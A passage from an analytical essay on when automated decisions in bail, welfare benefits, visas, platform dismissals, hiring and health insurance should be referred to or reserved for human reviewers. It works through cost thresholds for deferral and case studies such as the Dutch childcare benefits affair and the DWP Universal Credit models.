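Even complete information about outcomes wouldn't settle every case, as a later trial of the same bail tool in four Utah counties illustrates. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases in which judges decided from paper files, without a hearing. In this trial, the judges were harsher than the tool. When they couldn't see its recommendation, they demanded bail where it recommended release in 52.7% of all cases, compared with 46.1% when they could see it.

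Whether that change was an improvement depends partly on how bad one thinks it is to demand bail. The more weight the researchers gave to the harm of demanding bail, the wider the range of assumptions under which the recommendations helped. Someone who cares mainly about preventing crime could accept the same data and still doubt that the recommendations helped.

Imai and colleagues also point out that a risk score predicts only what a defendant will do if released without bail. Some defendants would stay out of trouble with or without bail, and some would be rearrested either way. Bail would keep others from committing a crime, and in some cases it might even cause one, perhaps because a defendant who can't pay loses his job. A high score doesn't show whether bail would restrain a defendant or have no effect. If a defendant would be rearrested either way, people can reasonably disagree about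 whether demanding bail was a mistake.

Australian officials who decide whether to cancel a job seeker's payment face a similar problem. Two conscientious officials could disagree about someone who missed a morning appointment but came in that afternoon. An agency can measure how often its officials agree, but they may agree because they share a prejudice. If the agency treats their past decisions as the correct answers, a model will score well by copying them, including any prejudice. c and f have no agreed values for this part of the decision, so the argument for having a human decide must be based on authority instead of accuracy. The agency can still measure how often its officials get the facts right, such as whether the job seeker did come in that afternoon.

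## Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

According to the accuracy formula, human review helps most where software is often wrong, so an agency can make better use of Osei's time by giving him only the doubtful files. In this arrangement, known as deferral, the software decides a case when its estimated chance of error is low and otherwise passes the case to a person. Suppose the software would get 390 of 10,000 claims wrong, and 300 of those errors would be among the 1,000 claims it rates as most doubtful. An official who read only those 1,000 files, a tenth of the total, could correct more than three quarters of the errors.

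### When a referral is worth its cost

The agency has to settle how doubtful a case must be before a person sees it. Let p be the software's chance of error on a case and h the chance that the official would get it wrong. L is the loss from a wrong decision and k the cost of the review, both in pounds. If the software decides, the expected loss is pL. If the official decides, it is hL plus the cost of the review. Referring the case is therefore cheaper when

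pL > hL + k

and dividing both sides by L gives the threshold:

p > h + k/L

If Osei is wrong 3% of the time and a review costs £40, the threshold depends on the stakes as follows:

| Loss from a wrong decision | k/L | Refer when the software's chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| £200 | 20% | 23% |
| £2,000 | 2% | 5% |
| £20,000 | 0.2% | 3.2% |

With £200 at stake, the software should decide even if it has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, because a review would cost more than it saves. However high the stakes, the threshold never drops below 3%, because below that point Osei is more likely to err than the software. When the stakes are high, the reviewer's accuracy matters much more than the cost of the review. At £20,000, halving the cost of a review lowers the threshold only from 3.2% to 3.1%, while halving Osei's error rate lowers it to 1.7%.

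The computer scientist C. K. Chow published a simpler version in 1970, for machines that could decline to classify an input. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for a yes-or-no question, where c is the cost of declining as a fraction of the cost of an error. The machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answers no if it is below c, and declines in between. At c = 0.2, it answers only when the probability of yes or of no is above 80%. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out that Chow's rule is the special case in which the second decider is always right. Setting h to zero in the formula above leaves p > k/L, so Chow's c is k/L.

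A machine following Chow's rule doesn't need exact probabilities. At c = 0.2, it gives the same answer whether the probability of yes is 0.88 or 0.96. An agency can therefore concentrate its testing on cases near the threshold.

A single L is too crude for Keane's claim, because a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful award. Suppose the first costs £20,000 and the second £2,000, and Osei errs 3% of the time in either direction. If q is the chance that a claimant is entitled to the benefit, the expected costs are:

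- automatic refusal: 20,000q
- automatic award: 2,000(1 − q)
- review: 40 + 0.03 × [20,000q + 2,000(1 − q)]

Automatic refusal costs least only when q is below about 0.5%, and automatic award only when q is above about 75%. Everyone in between should go to Osei. With these weights, considering only costs brings the agency close to a rule that only a person may issue a refusal.

### Referring cases the official is good at

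Osei is better at some kinds of case than others. He might misjudge 2% of back injuries, which he sees every day, and 15% of rare nerve diseases. With £2,000 at stake, the threshold is 4% for back injuries and 17% for nerve diseases. If the software has a 10% chance of being wrong on a file of each kind, the back injury should go to Osei and the nerve disease should stay with the software. A rule based only on the software's confidence would send both files to Osei or neither.

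In "learning to defer", a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to an expert. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) presents a method that trains two functions together, a classifier that predicts the answer and a "rejector" that chooses whether the classifier or the expert should give it. The training uses samples of the expert's past decisions, so the combination adapts to that expert. In principle, the classifier can then do poorly on cases the expert handles well and concentrate on the others.

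The experiments in that paper covered everyday images, offensive language and chest X-rays, partly with simulated experts. They support the method but give little indication of how well it would work with caseworkers. A benefits agency would also need many of Osei's decisions and the right answer for each, which it often doesn't know. If Osei changed jobs, the rejector would still be fitted to Osei's decisions.

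An agency that buys its model usually can't retrain it, but it can still learn a deferral rule for the finished model. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) proposes new rules of this kind and proves that one is equivalent to Chow's. For most agencies, a table of Osei's error rates by type of case would be a sensible start, and much easier than a learned rule to explain to a claimant who asks why no person read her file.

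### Where the threshold fails

The rule works only if p is about right. Suppose software reports a 2% chance of error on each of 10,000 claims, with £2,000 at stake in each, but gets 8% of them wrong. All the claims fall below the 5% threshold, so nobody reads them, and the agency makes 800 errors where it expected 200. Referring the claims to a person would have saved £60 a claim after the cost of the reviews, or £600,000 in total.

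Checking p, the chance of error, takes a lot of data when the stakes are high. With £20,000 at stake, the agency has to distinguish a 2% chance of error, which is below the threshold, from a 4% chance, which is above it. In 100 checked cases, these rates would produce about two and four errors, a difference that could easily be luck. In 1,000 cases, they would produce about 20 and 40.

Even perfectly calibrated software can be confident and wrong about Keane, because its rare errors could all be claims with a lost letter. A points table is worse, because it doesn't estimate the chance of error. The agency can deal with this by referring to a person any refusal where a document is outstanding, however confident the software is, but somebody has to think of that rule in advance.

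Software can often detect a claim that looks unlike anything in its training data. It is harder to detect an unusual person who looks ordinary on paper. A man who can walk 200 metres only once a day ticks the same box as someone who walks to work every morning, so the software assigns the same confidence to both results. He knows what the form leaves out, so the simplest remedy is to let him ask for a person to review his claim, as German taxpayers can on their returns. Random checks like those at Finnish Customs would catch some of the people who don't realise they should ask.

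If the software refers 1,500 claims a week and the staff can clear only 1,000, 5,000 claims will be waiting after ten weeks, and a new one will take five weeks to reach an official. Managers may tell staff to hurry, which raises h and makes each referral less useful. It would be better to rank the claims by what a review is expected to save, (p − h)L − k, and let the software decide the lowest-ranked claims. A claim with £20,000 at stake and a 10% chance of error would come before one with £2,000 at stake and a 40% chance, because reviewing it saves £1,360 on average, compared with £700 for the other.

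Doubtful cases also tend to be hard for people. Osei may be wrong on 3% of all files but on 12% of those the software refers, since contradictory medical letters confuse him too. At £2,000, this higher error rate raises the threshold from 5% to 14%, so an agency that measured h on ordinary files would refer too many. It would also set daily targets too high, because an official who used to close 200 mixed files a day can't close as many difficult ones.

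### When a referral means suspicion

Fraud detection uses similar software to send files to people, but for a different reason. Under deferral, Osei gets a file because the software can't decide the case with enough confidence, which doesn't suggest that the claimant did anything wrong. A fraud model sends him a file because the claimant resembles people who cheated. If he knows this, he starts reading with a reason to distrust her.

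Most of the people a good fraud model selects can still be innocent. If 2% of 100,000 claims are fraudulent and the model picks out 5,000, of which 600 are fraudulent, it does six times better than random selection, but the other 4,400 people have done nothing wrong. The cost k in the formula covers the official's time but not theirs, and they may spend days finding old payslips or go without money while they wait.

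### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In 2013, the Dutch tax authority began using a risk model to screen applications for childcare benefits. The model learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and it gave new ones a risk score. Its indicators included income and whether the applicant was a Dutch national. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials received no information about why an application had scored so high.

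An official in that position knows that something is supposed to be wrong but not what. If the score is high partly because the applicant is a foreigner, no document the applicant sends can address that reason. The official can only keep asking for paperwork, and almost anyone will eventually be missing a receipt. If officials had seen the reasons for the score, some might have objected to the use of nationality, and they could at least have checked whether a suspicion had any basis in the file.

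Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. Under the authority's strict reading of the law, a parent who couldn't prove the full contribution lost the benefit for the whole year, so a missing receipt could be ruinous. A mother who had received €12,000 and could document €1,800 of a €2,000 contribution might have to repay all €12,000, whereas under a proportionate rule she would have repaid about €1,200. The country's highest administrative court accepted the strict reading until October 2019.

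The affair affected tens of thousands of families, and many fell deep into debt. A parliamentary inquiry called it an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for handling nationality data in unlawful and discriminatory ways, including in the risk model.

Besides the parents flagged by the model, investigators pursued whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency, and the all-or-nothing rule was just as harsh on them. Removing nationality from the model would have changed which families officials investigated, but a family under investigation could still have lost its entire childcare benefit because of €200.

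Selecting people for checks can also make a bias look justified. Suppose 5% of claims contain errors in each of two equally large groups, and a model sends officials 1,000 claims from one group and 200 from the other. The officials will find about 50 errors in the first group and 10 in the second. If the next version of the model learns from these counts and treats unchecked claims as correct, it will rate the first group as five times as risky. Checking some claims at random prevents this, because the model then has examples that its earlier scores did not select.

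### Choosing Universal Credit claims for review

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing a model to identify Universal Credit claims for review, and that staff would make all the decisions. Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that these reviews check whether people receive the right amount, and that a claim may be at risk of error because DWP is paying too little.

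Four weeks earlier, DWP had answered a parliamentary question from the MP Ben Spencer. Spencer had asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), DWP replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it gave none of the figures.

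That answer is compatible with the test, because a case review is not a fraud investigation. But the word "directly" means a model could still select a claim for review and the reviewer could then call in investigators. In the same answer, DWP listed the expansion of Targeted Case Reviews among its work on fraud, error and debt. A claimant whose review led to an investigation would reasonably want to know that a model had selected their claim.

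DWP has published more about an older model, which scores requests for Universal Credit advances. An advance is money that a new claimant can get before the first regular payment. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's fairness assessment of requests from April 2024 to March 2025, compares how often the model referred requests from different groups and how often officials then refused them. It counts a referral as correct if the official refused the advance.

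| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

The result for people aged 55 to 65 is the worst of these, because the model referred them far more often and was right less often. If the model referred 100 of every 10,000 requests from people aged 35 to 44 and officials refused 20 of them, the ratios imply that it would refer 280 of every 10,000 requests from people aged 55 to 65 and officials would refuse about 32. About 248 people in the older group would have come under suspicion for a request that officials approved, compared with 80 in the younger group. The ratios for people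 over 65 were more extreme, but that group made up only 0.1% of the data.

The nationality figures are harder to judge. Referrals of non-UK nationals were correct about as often as referrals of UK nationals, so by that measure the model was equally accurate for both. But it referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often, so the innocent among them were also much more likely to face a check. If fraudulent requests are more common in one group, an agency generally can't equalise both the accuracy of referrals and the burden on innocent people. DWP also points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a high rate of fraud among requests that appear to come from a group doesn't mean its members cheat more.

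DWP has assured the body that monitors EU citizens' rights in the UK that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, according to IMA (2026). If so, the model differs from the Dutch one in an important way, but its results could still be unequal because other facts, such as a short work history in Britain, can stand in for nationality. The assessment also couldn't test for differences by race, sex or disability, because too few of the people referred had answered the equality questions. The low referral rate in the last row doesn't fill the gap on disability, because reporting an illness is not the same as being disabled.

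The best part of DWP's design is that the official who receives a request doesn't see its risk rating and isn't told that the model referred it. Low-risk requests arrive in the same stream, so the official can't treat a file's arrival as evidence of fraud. Dutch officials, by contrast, knew that they were looking at a high-scoring application. Hiding the score also makes DWP's figures more credible, because an official who knew it might refuse a request on that basis and make the model appear correct. Officials still need to know what to check. A note that two records give different addresses, for example, would help without passing on a general suspicion.

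DWP found the model 2.9 times better at identifying fraudulent requests than a random sample, which it describes as half low-risk and half high-risk requests. If half the sample really was high-risk and every request counted equally, the ratio could hardly exceed 2, so DWP presumably adjusted the sample to represent all requests. The underlying rates would be worth publishing, because a model that is correct for 29% of the people it flags and one that is correct for 2.9% can both be 2.9 times better than chance, but the second wrongly flags many more people for each fraud it finds.

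The financial gain seems modest. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. DWP paid out £0.8 billion in advances in the 2024–25 financial year alone. The savings figure excludes any fraud the model deterred, and DWP says the model contributed to a fall of more than half in this kind of fraud. But other controls also contributed, and DWP's assessment doesn't separate their effects.

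DWP concluded that concerns about discrimination or harm to legitimate claimants were minimal, though it decided to retrain the model. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* draws on the department's internal documents and describes the model as "riddled with algorithmic bias". The published ratios support Big Brother Watch on the size of the disparities. DWP's stronger point is that the consequences were small, since a referred request that staff approved reached the claimant a median of one day later than an unreferred one.

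That reassurance doesn't apply to case reviews, which examine benefits people already live on. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026), a claimant describes the harm she suffered when DWP repeatedly reviewed her Universal Credit claim, although it knew about her history of suicidal thoughts. Her account isn't evidence about the new model, but a model could easily cause the same kind of repeated reviews. If her circumstances stayed the same, so would her score, and she would remain near the top of the list after every review that found nothing wrong. DWP could prevent this by exempting people from further reviews for a year after they pass one, unless it learns something new that justifies another.

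## Refusals and dismissals that only a person may decide

Deferral sends a person the cases in which software is unsure, and a fraud model sends them the ones that look suspicious. Under another arrangement, which depends only on the outcome, software may grant a claim by itself but must send a person every claim it can't grant, and only that person may refuse it. VA runs its automated death benefit this way. The cost formula for Keane's claim came close to the same rule.

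### What a grant-only system does well and badly

If Keane's file is complete, her payments start the same night. If the letter about her walking is missing, the software sends the file to Osei, who can phone her doctor. The design is based on the claim that a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful award. If she were wrongly refused, Keane would have to notice the mistake and challenge it while ill. A wrongful award leaves nobody without money for rent, although the agency may later demand repayment from a claimant who has already spent the money.

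Unlike a threshold, this rule doesn't require a reliable estimate of how likely the software is to make an error, so an agency can use it with a points table. It is also easy to enforce, since any refusal not decided by an official breaks the rule.

A wrong grant can sometimes do more harm than a wrong refusal. For example, wrongly granting a gun licence can lead to a death. People who cheat can also learn which claims nobody reads, so an agency that automatically pays every claim under £500 will soon receive many false claims just below that limit. Having an official check a random share of grants makes cheating riskier and shows the agency how common it is.

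The rule also gives little protection when there isn't enough for everyone. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) presents a model for distributing humanitarian aid that ranks households and queues them for human review, but may never reject anyone. Nobody has trained it on real data yet. If 1,000 households qualify and the money covers only 300, the household in 900th place gets nothing, even though neither software nor a person has refused it. Nowak has people set the weights behind the ranking, and in a rationed scheme, who sets those weights matters more than who signs the refusals.

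Claimants whom the software doesn't approve may also wait longer. Suppose ten officers used to handle 1,000 applications a week, of which 800 deserved approval. Software now approves 600 of those 800, and the officers get the other 400 applications. If the agency keeps all ten officers, they have more time for each application. But if it keeps only four, and each application takes 50% longer on average because the easy ones are gone, they finish about 267 a week and the backlog grows by about 133 a week.

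The officers' expectations may change too. They used to refuse one application in five, but now half the files they see deserve refusal, so they may start to read a vague bank statement as one more reason to refuse. Suppose they used to wrongly refuse 16 applicants a week, all with difficult files that still reach them. If the new routine raises that number to 20, automation has caused four wrongful refusals a week, even though the software refuses no one. If the extra time lowers it to 10, automation has prevented six. An agency should measure the change in wrongful refusals before it calls the design safe.

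### Visitor visas in Canada

In 2017, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) tested automatic approval of online visitor visa applications from China. According to Meurrens on Immigration's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, the system sorted applications into risk tiers, approved those in the lowest tier, and left the medium and high tiers to officers. In January 2022, IRCC (2022) extended this kind of sorting to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada.

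Suppose a nurse in Manila applies to visit her sister in Toronto. The system first checks whether her case is routine, using rules that come partly from officers and partly from data analysis. If it is, the system finds her eligible, meaning she meets the conditions for a visitor visa. An officer then decides whether she is admissible (a criminal record could rule her out, for example) and makes the final decision. If her case isn't routine, an officer assesses both eligibility and admissibility.

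Splitting the decision in two addresses much of the safety concern, because a dangerous applicant still needs a person's approval. Canada goes further and lets software give the final approval for some electronic travel authorisations and some applications under an emergency programme for Ukrainians, according to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*. Travellers who don't need a visa must get an electronic travel authorisation before flying to Canada.

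IRCC's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for the minister, states that none of the department's AI tools can refuse an application or recommend a refusal. The promise about recommendations is harder to keep, because an officer who has to assess the nurse's eligibility can tell that the software didn't approve it. Approved files arrive with eligibility already decided. The officer may count the missing approval against the nurse without knowing the reason for it.

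A system that never refuses anyone can also discriminate. Suppose 1,000 genuine visitors apply from each of two countries, and officers wrongly refuse 5% of those they assess. If software approves 700 from the first country, perhaps because more of them have travelled before, officers assess the other 300 and wrongly refuse 15. If it approves 300 from the second, officers assess 700 and wrongly refuse 35. The officers treat both groups alike and the software refuses nobody, but genuine visitors from the second country are more than twice as likely to be refused.

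IRCC's published evaluations don't resolve these questions. Canada's National Research Council reviewed the system in 2018, but IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* says the review doesn't cover everything in the government's 2019 directive on automated decisions. Researchers at the University of Toronto compared the department's assessment with thousands of posts in online forums for immigrants. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that refused applicants often can't find out whether automated sorting affected their case. Forum posts overrepresent people with problems, so they are good evidence of confusion but not of wrong decisions.

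IRCC could learn more by taking a random 1,000 routine applications that would have been approved automatically and mixing them, unmarked, with the others that officers review. If officers refused 40 of them, either the software approves too easily or the officers refuse too readily. Senior officers could reread the 40 files to find out which.

### Dismissing a platform worker

A platform such as Uber can dismiss a driver by switching off an account. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for doing this automatically between 2018 and 2022. Drivers were deactivated temporarily for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently if their ratings stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The French regulator CNIL, which had passed on the complaints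 of 171 drivers, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). No court has yet confirmed these regulatory findings. Uber has appealed, and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The Board says Uber has stopped the violations.

The regulator relied on Article 22, which has exceptions. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, allows none for dismissals. Its Article 10 requires a person to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any other decision that does equivalent harm. The rule applies to self-employed drivers as well as employees.

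The same article also requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years and with workers' representatives involved, how automated decisions affect people. Platforms must have enough staff for this, with the training and authority to override the software, and may not punish them for overriding it. The ban on punishment would have helped the Polish counsellors who feared trouble with their supervisors.

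Article 11 also requires a platform that suspends a driver with the help of an automated system to give written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. The driver can ask for a human review, and the platform must reply within two weeks.

The directive leaves open how much the person has to do. The overseers need training and authority, but the sentence on dismissals requires only "a human being". A court would probably read the two rules together and reject a platform's argument that a clerk who confirms 300 suspensions an hour is enough, since otherwise the ban would achieve almost nothing. National legislators could remove the doubt by requiring meaningful involvement.

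Some evidence suggests that the problem is large. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said they were later cleared of wrongdoing. These figures are self-reported, and workers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. But even if the true figures were half as high, the harm to workers' livelihoods would be serious.

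Requiring a person to decide every suspension can put passengers at risk. If a passenger reports at two in the morning that her driver is drunk, the platform should block the driver's account within minutes. Under the directive, it needs someone awake to do this, which may be hard for a small company, though a large one can afford it. The directive could reasonably have allowed short automatic suspensions for safety, followed by a human decision within a few hours.

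Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to a count by EUobserver cited in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Simet and Bacciarelli reported a day before the deadline that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. A directive generally gives a worker no rights against a private company until it is written into national law, so a German courier whose account is closed this week can rely on Article 22 but not on the directive's stricter rule.

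### Rejection at the first sift

Derek Mobley, an American over forty, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. According to *Hiring Discrimination Lawsuit Claiming Ageism*, some rejections arrived within minutes or hours, including overnight, which he offers as evidence that no person had read his applications. US federal law doesn't generally require a person to read job applications, so his case against Workday is about discrimination by race, age and disability. The court has still had to consider what it means for software to reject somebody.

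Workday argued that its system doesn't recommend applicants because it can't reject them without some participation by the employer. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) that this argument did not address Mobley's claim that the software takes part in the decision, which is broader than a claim of automatic rejection. One of Workday's tools compares an applicant's skills with the job and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Judge Rita Lin thought that someone rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation. The CJEU responded similarly to SCHUFA, which had also said that its customers made the decisions.

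That order let Mobley notify other applicants over forty that they could join the age claim. On 6 March 2026 Lin ruled that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants from practices that disadvantage older people, even unintentionally, according to HR Dive (2026). On 22 June she let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there. Under that law Workday can be directly liable for its own conduct, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She also dismissed one plaintiff's new race claim and a new theory about how Workday hires its own staff.

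None of these rulings finds that Workday discriminated. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It adds that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. This point would be strong only if it compared rates, because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. The tool could halve an older applicant's chances and still produce the same two outcomes. The rates are hard to calculate because the data Workday handed over contains no ages. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

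Legislators require a person to decide dismissals more readily than first-round rejections, partly because of the time involved. Reading 2,000 applications at three minutes each takes 100 hours, while a company may dismiss only two or three people a year. With one job to fill, an employer also has to turn down 1,999 of those applicants even if it judges them perfectly. As with rationed aid, a ban on automatic rejection would change little, because a recruiter can let software rank everyone, interview the top 20 and wait until the job is filled to formally reject the rest.

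The two decisions also affect people differently. A dismissed driver loses an income she has planned her life around, and is often accused of something such as fraud, which calls for evidence about her own conduct. A rejected applicant usually misses out on something she was unlikely to get, and nobody has accused her of anything.

This holds for one application, but if many employers use the same tool and it underrates the same person each time, she may be out of work for years, which is worse than losing one of several driving apps. That is roughly what Mobley says happened to him. Having a recruiter at each company confirm each rejection would be expensive, and the recruiters would see the same low rating. Testing the tool across employers would do more good, as would having recruiters read a random few per cent of the low-rated applications without seeing the rating. If a recruiter wanted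 to interview a quarter of those applicants, that would reveal a serious fault in the tool. Applicants still have some protection under EU law in the meantime, since Article 22 can cover a fully automatic first sift.

### Refusing to pay for medical care

California applies the grant-only design to health insurance. Since January 2025, *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (California Legislature, 2024) has barred software from denying, delaying or modifying care on the ground of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make those decisions. The statute doesn't stop software from approving care. Including delay was sensible, because delaying a patient's operation for two months has the same effect as refusing it for that time.

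An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that licensed clinicians could already deny such requests under the old law. The bill's useful addition is that the clinician must review and consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and her individual circumstances. The bill's sponsor, Josh Becker, argued in a statement published by the California State Senate that an algorithm doesn't fully know a patient's history. A doctor who hasn't read the patient's file has the same limitation.

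The best-known allegation of denial by algorithm concerns older people with Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the federal Medicare programme. This law mostly doesn't reach them, because federal law displaces most state rules for their plans. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, used a model called nH Predict to estimate how long an older patient would need care after leaving hospital. The estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used the model to cut off care, as Payerchin reported that month in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*. UnitedHealth denies that the model makes coverage decisions and says it is a guide to planning care.

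The complaint puts the model's error rate at 90%, a figure still repeated as fact. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the complaint puts the share of patients who appeal at about 0.2%. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Those reversals are troubling, but they are little evidence of how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong.

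In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but let those for breach of contract continue. The company's policy documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and a court can examine whether it kept that promise. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that the case has since forced UnitedHealth to hand over internal information. In late September Potter, a long-standing critic of the insurance industry, described the case as ongoing. No court has found that the model wrongly denied anyone care.

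At Cigna, another large insurer, doctors did sign the denials. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that a system called PxDx compared the code for a test with the codes for diagnoses that Cigna accepted as a reason for it, and that company doctors then signed denials for the mismatches in batches. Internal documents showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Patients sued, and a federal judge in California let part of their case proceed in 2025, again without deciding whether their account is true. A denial may leave the patient with a bill, but Cigna replies that PxDx is simple sorting software for cheap, common tests, and that it runs after treatment, so nobody goes without care.

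Signing 300,000 denials takes doctors 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each, which is two months' work for about 75 doctors. The time saved explains the appeal of batch signing better than any belief in the software does. Some tests may cost less than five minutes of a doctor's time, and the insurer would do better to pay for those.

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, used to require approval before treatment only rarely. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called WISeR in six states, covering selected services such as skin substitutes and certain nerve stimulators. Technology companies use AI to check requests, and a licensed clinician must make the final check before any recommendation not to pay. Formally, this is the California design. But the government pays the companies a share of what it saves when they prevent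 unnecessary care, so the clinician works for a firm that can earn more by recommending against payment. Medicare adjusts the payments for quality, which reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. A flat fee per request would be safer.

### Can a signature given in seconds comply?

Under California's statute, a doctor who denies care without opening the patient's records has broken the law, because the doctor must consider the patient's history and can't do so without seeing it. The statute rightly sets no minimum time for this. A request for a second knee scan may fail because the first was last week, and a doctor can see that in 20 seconds. The Platform Work Directive is less clear, since someone who merely clicks "suspend" has arguably taken a decision. In Canada, IRCC says that only officers refuse applications, but it doesn't say how long they spend looking at them.

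A patient can't tell from the letter which kind of review she got. The insurer's computers usually can:

| Record | What would show that nobody considered the case | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Documents opened | The doctor signed without opening the patient's records | The screen already displayed the relevant page |
| Time on the file | Most denials took less time than reading one page | One document settled the matter |
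| Method of signing | One click denied 50 requests | The doctor had read each file beforehand |
| Wording of the reasons | Patients with different histories got identical text | They all lacked the same document |

The list of opened documents is the most useful of these because it is hard to explain away. Review time is weaker evidence, and companies that know a regulator measures it can disable the "deny" button for the first two minutes. Neither record can prove that a doctor thought about the relevant pages after opening them. A blind second assessment, like the one suggested for aged care, would test that. If independent doctors would have approved a third of the denied requests, the original review was poor, however long it took.

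These records belong to the company, and patients usually get them only by suing. The plaintiffs against UnitedHealth needed years and a court order to see internal documents. A legislature could require insurers to keep the logs and to list in every denial letter the documents the reviewer opened. If her surgeon's letter was missing from the list, a patient would know what to complain about the day she read the denial.

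## Human review after the decision

A list of the documents a reviewer opened helps a patient only if she then complains. In many systems, software decides, the decision takes effect, and a person looks at the case only if somebody asks. This saves staff time on undisputed decisions and is roughly what the safeguards in Article 22 require. But several conditions must hold before it helps Keane.

### From the letter to the back payment

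Suppose software refuses Keane at 12 points because her doctor's letter never reached the file. She has to know about the refusal before she can challenge it, and if the agency posts the notice to an online account she last opened two years ago, she is unlikely to see it. The notice also has to explain that software made the decision, that she can ask for a person to review it, and the deadline for asking.

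The claimant also needs reasons that are specific enough to check. If she reads "no points for walking, because we hold no medical evidence", she knows which letter to send, which she couldn't work out from "You do not meet the criteria". She needs to be able to request a review by phone or on paper as well as online, with a deadline that a sick person can meet. If the decision stops an existing payment, she may also need the money to continue during the review, or she could lose her flat before she wins.

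The reviewer has to consider the claim afresh. Adding 6 and 6 again will only produce the same 12, so the reviewer must be free to accept the missing letter and award the benefit. The reviewer should also have taken no part in the refusal.

Finally, the agency has to pay what it owes and correct the file, or next year's automatic check may refuse the claimant again. In Michigan, a woman said the unemployment agency sent her husband another demand, for $6,000, weeks after a judge had cleared him, according to *Ruling awaited on class-action suit against UI Agency*, a press report republished by InsuranceNewsNet.

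### How many errors appeals correct

Let e be the share of refusals that are wrong, r the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and s the share of those appeals that succeed. Appeals correct a share e × r × s of all refusals, so the share that stays wrong is

e − ers = e(1 − rs)

Suppose an agency issues 10,000 refusals, of which 800 are wrong. If people appeal 5% of the wrong refusals and win 80% of those 40 appeals, the agency corrects 32. The other 768 wrong refusals stand, so the error rate falls from 8% to 7.68%.

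Better reviewers would correct few additional errors. Even if all 40 people who appealed won, 760 wrong refusals would remain. Raising r, the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, from 5% to 25% with the same reviewers would correct 160. But r is hard to raise because it depends on every step before the review. If 90% of wronged people read the notice, 60% of those realise that something is wrong, and half of those ask in time, r is only 27%. If 80% of appeals succeed, the agency would correct about 173 of the 800 errors, leaving more than three quarters uncorrected even though no single step works terribly.

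The formula leaves out the mistakes that reviewers add by awarding benefits to people whom the software rightly refused, which worried Huq.

### Why the success rate is not the error rate

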